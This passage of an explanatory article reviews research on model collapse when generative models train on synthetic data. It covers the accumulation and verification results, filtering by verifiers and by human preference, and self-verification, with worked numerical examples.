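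If each new batch contains new real data and a constant share p of synthetic data, the error of the equally weighted mean falls toward zero for every p below 1, so collapse in the sense of unbounded error does not occur. When p is below one half, the error falls in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, as it would with purely real data. Above one half, the scaling law gets worse, and the error falls as t^(−2(1−p)). With 90% synthetic data, this rate is t^(−0.2), so halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

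Classification can fail more completely. Amin and colleagues consider empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training set. Suppose one rare case makes up 1/T of the data. A first batch of T examples misses it about 37% of the time, and the model then has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, later synthetic labels repeat it, and only real labels correct it. When more than half the labels are synthetic, the wrong ones may stay in the majority forever. If three quarters are synthetic, the chance of this is at least one half.

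The permanent error is small in this example because the case is rare, and it can be avoided. Any label that contradicts the previous model's answer must come from the real source. Amin and colleagues use this fact to build an algorithm whose error falls to zero for any synthetic share below 100%. The algorithm needs access to the previous model and an estimate of the synthetic share, and the proof does not account for how much computation the algorithm takes.

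### The dispute with "Strong Model Collapse"

*Strong Model Collapse* concludes that any constant share of synthetic data stops a model from improving. This seems to contradict the accumulation results because the papers use different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether error stays bounded, while *Strong Model Collapse* tests whether it keeps falling as it would with clean data. In the regression example, accumulation meets only the first standard. After 20 generations, the training set has 200,000 examples and the error is 0.016, which is 32 times the 0.0005 it would be with 200,000 real examples.

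The accumulation theorem and *Strong Model Collapse* also make different assumptions about what is wrong with synthetic data. In the theorem, the only flaw is sampling error, so making every batch ten times larger reduces the final error about tenfold. *Strong Model Collapse* assumes a fixed offset, which no amount of data removes.

The regression loop's π²/6 bound no longer holds if the labels in every synthetic batch are shifted by the same amount b, for example because the generator always narrows its output. Under accumulation, the shift at generation k enters with weight 1/k, so the total is b(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k), which reaches 2.6b after 20 generations and grows without limit. If the share of real data stays constant, as in Bertrand and colleagues' loop, the total instead settles at λb, or 0.25b when λ = 0.25.

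The experiments don't settle which assumption is closer to the truth. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled stories at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows the output considerably, the smallest model's test error in the fourth generation was still only 1.75 under accumulation, compared with 5.82 under replacement. But four generations are too few to reveal logarithmic growth.

A fine-tuning experiment by Kazdan and colleagues favors the fixed offset. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on mixtures of real and synthetic answers to users' requests. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the test error. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it, and purely real datasets did better than mixed datasets with ten times as many real examples. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this, because the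 model that wrote the synthetic answers was trained on the full real dataset of about 12,500 examples.

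## The case that checking synthetic data prevents collapse

Feng, Dohmatob and three colleagues followed *A Tale of Tails* with a more hopeful paper, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025). It argues that models can train safely on synthetic data if a verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, first discards enough of the errors. The title of the first version, from 2024, said that scaling up with synthetic data requires "reinforcement", which the final version changed to "verification".

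### When correct labels stay in the majority

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a generator labels a share p of the questions wrongly. A verifier keeps each correct example with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. After checking, correct examples make up φ(1 − p) of the original dataset and wrong ones ψp. Correct labels are in the majority if φ(1 − p) > ψp, which rearranges to

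p < p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Without checking, φ and ψ are equal and p* is 0.5. A perfect verifier has ψ = 0 and p* = 1, so it can make the data usable even when the generator is nearly always wrong.

With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, p* is 0.75. If the generator gets 70% of 1,000 labels wrong, the verifier keeps 270 correct examples and 210 wrong ones, so 56% are correct. If the generator gets 80% wrong, the verifier keeps 180 correct examples and 240 wrong ones, so 43% are correct. The threshold depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ, so a verifier that keeps 9% of correct examples and 3% of wrong ones has the same threshold, but the generator must produce ten times as much data to fill the same training set.

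Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a linear classifier trained on the remaining data agrees with the best possible classifier 100% of the time if p is below p* and 0% of the time if p is above it.

The jump is so sharp because, with unlimited data, even the slightest majority is certain to prevail. Suppose a learner adopts whichever label it sees most often for a question. If 56% of the labels are correct, a vote among 11 of them gives the right answer about 66% of the time, a vote among 101 about 90% of the time, and a vote among 1,001 more than 99.99% of the time. If only 43% are correct, a vote among 101 gives the right answer about 7% of the time, and more data lowers that chance further.

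*Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input features. Accuracy then changes smoothly with the error rate, and the sudden jump is a special case.

More data can also hurt when the verifier is only fairly good. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. This is likely because a verifier that consistently misses the same errors leaves a fixed bias in the data, which matters more as sampling error shrinks.

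### A test on eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space, and standard software computes them exactly. The generator had trained on 200,000 correct examples, and 20.2% of its answers were right at 1% tolerance.

The model could generate much better answers than it chose. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, the best one was right 60.4% of the time, while the one it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time.

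The researchers then trained new models on the generator's answers to new matrices. With 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on, the new model was worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

Checking helped less when Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the generator itself. Fine-tuning on a million answers within 2% of the truth lowered the generator's accuracy at 2% tolerance from about 66% to 61.8%, whereas a new model trained from scratch on the same answers reached 72.1%.

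To test the threshold, Feng and colleagues made the verifier imperfect by letting some wrong answers through. With 10 million examples, the new model began to outperform the generator when p* was about 0.65. They describe this as close to the generator's error rate, which is the turning point according to the theorem.

The match is loose. The generator's error rate was 80%, so p* should have had to reach 0.80, which means letting through at most 25% of the wrong answers. The new model did as well as the generator at a p* of 0.65, which means letting through 54% of them. Only about a third of the answers it trained on were right by this standard.

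One reason is that wrong answers here are often close to correct. Two thirds of the generator's answers were within 2% of the truth, so many of those that failed the 1% test were still useful. Wrong answers can also differ, whereas in the theorem they are all the same. Under the theorem, accuracy without checking would be zero, but a model trained on a million unchecked examples got 14.5% right.

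Accuracy rose steadily with p*, but this only weakly supports the formula. In this experiment p* depends only on how many wrong answers pass the check, so any measure of that would have given the same ranking.

### A test on news summaries

Feng and colleagues' comparison of different kinds of verifier is more informative. They took 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of them, then had it summarize all the articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with the professional one.

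They compared three ways of selecting summaries for training. The first kept those with the highest scores, a method that requires the professional summaries. The second kept those with the highest probability under Llama 3, a newer model they had fine-tuned on the full dataset. The third kept those with the highest probability under the generator itself.

Selecting summaries by score worked best. A model trained on only the top-scoring eighth of the synthetic summaries outperformed one trained on all the professional summaries. Selecting summaries with Llama 3 worked no better than selecting them at random, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator. When Llama 2 selected from its own output, the resulting model was better than the generator.

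The measured values of p*, adapted to scores between 0 and 1, matched this ranking. A model that writes well can be a poor verifier because p* depends on which of the generator's errors the verifier catches. Measuring p* requires some correct answers, but far fewer than a training set does.

Llama 2's success seems to contradict the eigenvalue result, where the model couldn't pick its own best answers. Feng and colleagues point out that the eigenvalue model chose among answers to the same question, while Llama 2 chose among different news articles. Llama 2 had not trained on most of those articles, so the selected data contained new information. New articles can't be the whole explanation, since random selection drew on the same articles and did not beat the generator. Llama 2's probabilities probably also helped identify articles it could summarize well.

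### What the threshold leaves out

The theorem covers one round of training in which the generator labels real inputs, so rare inputs still reach the training set. In *A Tale of Tails*, the generator never produces them. A verifier cannot restore them, because it can only discard examples. El Firdoussi and colleagues allow for synthetic inputs, drawn from a distribution that the generator estimated from limited data, and find that errors in this estimate lower accuracy even when the labels are checked.

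The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently of the others. Keeping the top eighth of a dataset violates this assumption because the cutoff depends on the whole dataset, though with many examples it barely depends on any one of them.

A more serious problem is that p, φ and ψ are averages. Suppose the generator mislabels 10% of easy questions and 90% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. The average error rate is 50%, below the threshold of 75% in the earlier example. But three quarters of the hard questions that this verifier keeps have wrong labels. A model that can tell hard questions from easy ones will learn the wrong answers to the hard ones.

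### What happens over many rounds

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a replacement loop with a verifier, again in linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate of the true coefficients. It accepts an example if the label is close enough to the value predicted from that estimate, and it outputs only yes or no.

The labels the verifier accepts pull the model toward the verifier's prediction. The model's synthetic labels scatter evenly around its own prediction, but the accepted range is centered on the verifier's. If the two predictions differ, the verifier rejects more labels on the side farther from its prediction, so the average of the remaining labels moves toward that prediction. Without a verifier, the average stays at the model's prediction, apart from sampling error.

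Yi and colleagues prove that each round reduces the distance between the model's coefficients and the verifier's by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling error. If the number of accepted examples grows without limit, the model converges to the verifier's coefficients. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the coefficients the model converges to.

A calculation with one coefficient shows how early gains can reverse. Let V be the expected squared error of the first model, which is right on average, and let Δ be the verifier's error. Suppose synthetic data are unlimited and each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the verifier. After k rounds, the expected squared error is

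a²V + (1 − a)²Δ², where a = 0.8ᵏ.

The first term is the remaining original error, and the second is the error that comes from the verifier. With V = 0.04 and Δ = 0.3, the total falls to 0.028 after two rounds. By the fifth round it rises to 0.045, which is higher than at the start, and it eventually approaches Δ² = 0.09.

In the long run, checking helps only if the verifier's coefficients are closer to the truth than the first model's. Under the paper's analysis, collapse can still occur when the verifier is strongly biased, although the abstract says that retraining with an external verifier "will not cause model collapse".

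Yi and colleagues tested the loop on a variational autoencoder initially trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. The verifier was a classifier trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, and each new model trained on the 10% of synthetic images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for an autoencoder trained directly on those 60,000 images. Output deteriorated badly without a verifier, and verifiers trained on fewer real images improved it less or made it worse.

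They also ran 15 rounds of news summarization with a 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, keeping the summaries that best matched human ones. Scores rose and then leveled off. Without checking, scores fluctuated around their starting level rather than falling, so this experiment shows that checking can improve a model but not that it prevented collapse.

The proof uses synthetic inputs arranged along fixed perpendicular directions. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) instead draws inputs from the distribution the model will be used on.

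### When people select what they like

People who generate several images and publish their favorite are also verifiers, but they select for appeal. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) studies a loop in which each model trains on outputs that people prefer, with preferences represented by a reward for each output. With unlimited data, the model converges to the outputs with the highest reward, which maximizes the average reward but collapses diversity.

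Even a mild preference can have this effect. Suppose a model produces ten kinds of image equally often, and people keep one kind 20% more often than each of the others. If each new model exactly reproduces the proportions of the kept images, the favorite's share rises from 10% to about 50% after 12 rounds and 96% after 30.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes such a drift on CIFAR-10, where the model produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred class. Mixing in real data brought the output closer to the real distribution. In the calculation above, the favorite's share would settle at about 12% if real data with equal shares made up half of every training set. But in the paper's experiments, a small amount of real data was not enough when some curators made hostile choices.

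### Where the verifier's information comes from

The strongest claim for checking is that a model can verify its own output. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model filter its outputs by its own confidence scores. They prove that without the filter, errors grow exponentially unless there is enough real data, and that the filter alone can prevent collapse even when all training data are synthetic.

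This is compatible with the eigenvalue result if two conditions hold. First, confidence has to track correctness, which it did not do among the 50 candidates for each matrix. Second, confidence has to mean more than high probability. In the Gaussian loop, keeping only the half of the samples that are most probable under the model would cut the variance to about 14% of its previous value in a single round.

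Second, the goal must be to avoid decline. Confidence scores depend only on what the model has already learned, so filtering by them adds no new facts about the world, but it may still remove bad samples before the next model learns from them. Feng and colleagues had the harder goal of selecting answers better than the generator's usual ones.

Other evidence on whether confidence tracks correctness is mixed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models are still weak at verifying their own answers, and that training them to answer better doesn't make them correspondingly better at checking. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) finds that the value of such checks depends strongly on the task and the model. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan,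 2026) describes the verifier as the bottleneck in self-improvement, partly because models get no direct training signal for catching their own errors.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) combines an external source of labels, which can be weak, with a reliable function for judging quality. Suppose that in each round the external source correctly answers only 10% of the questions the model still gets wrong. If the quality function rejects every wrong answer and the model learns the rest, then after 22 rounds the model still gets fewer than a tenth of the original questions wrong.

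The result depends heavily on how well the quality function rejects wrong answers. If it accepted 20% of them, it would accept 18 wrong answers for every 10 correct ones, and the model would learn mostly errors.

The disagreement over self-verification is therefore about where the verifier's information comes from. For eigenvalues, a computer can supply it with very little computation. In the digit experiment, it came from 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator was trained on. A developer who has no such source must rely on information already in the model, and it is unclear how much of that information the model's confidence scores can recover.
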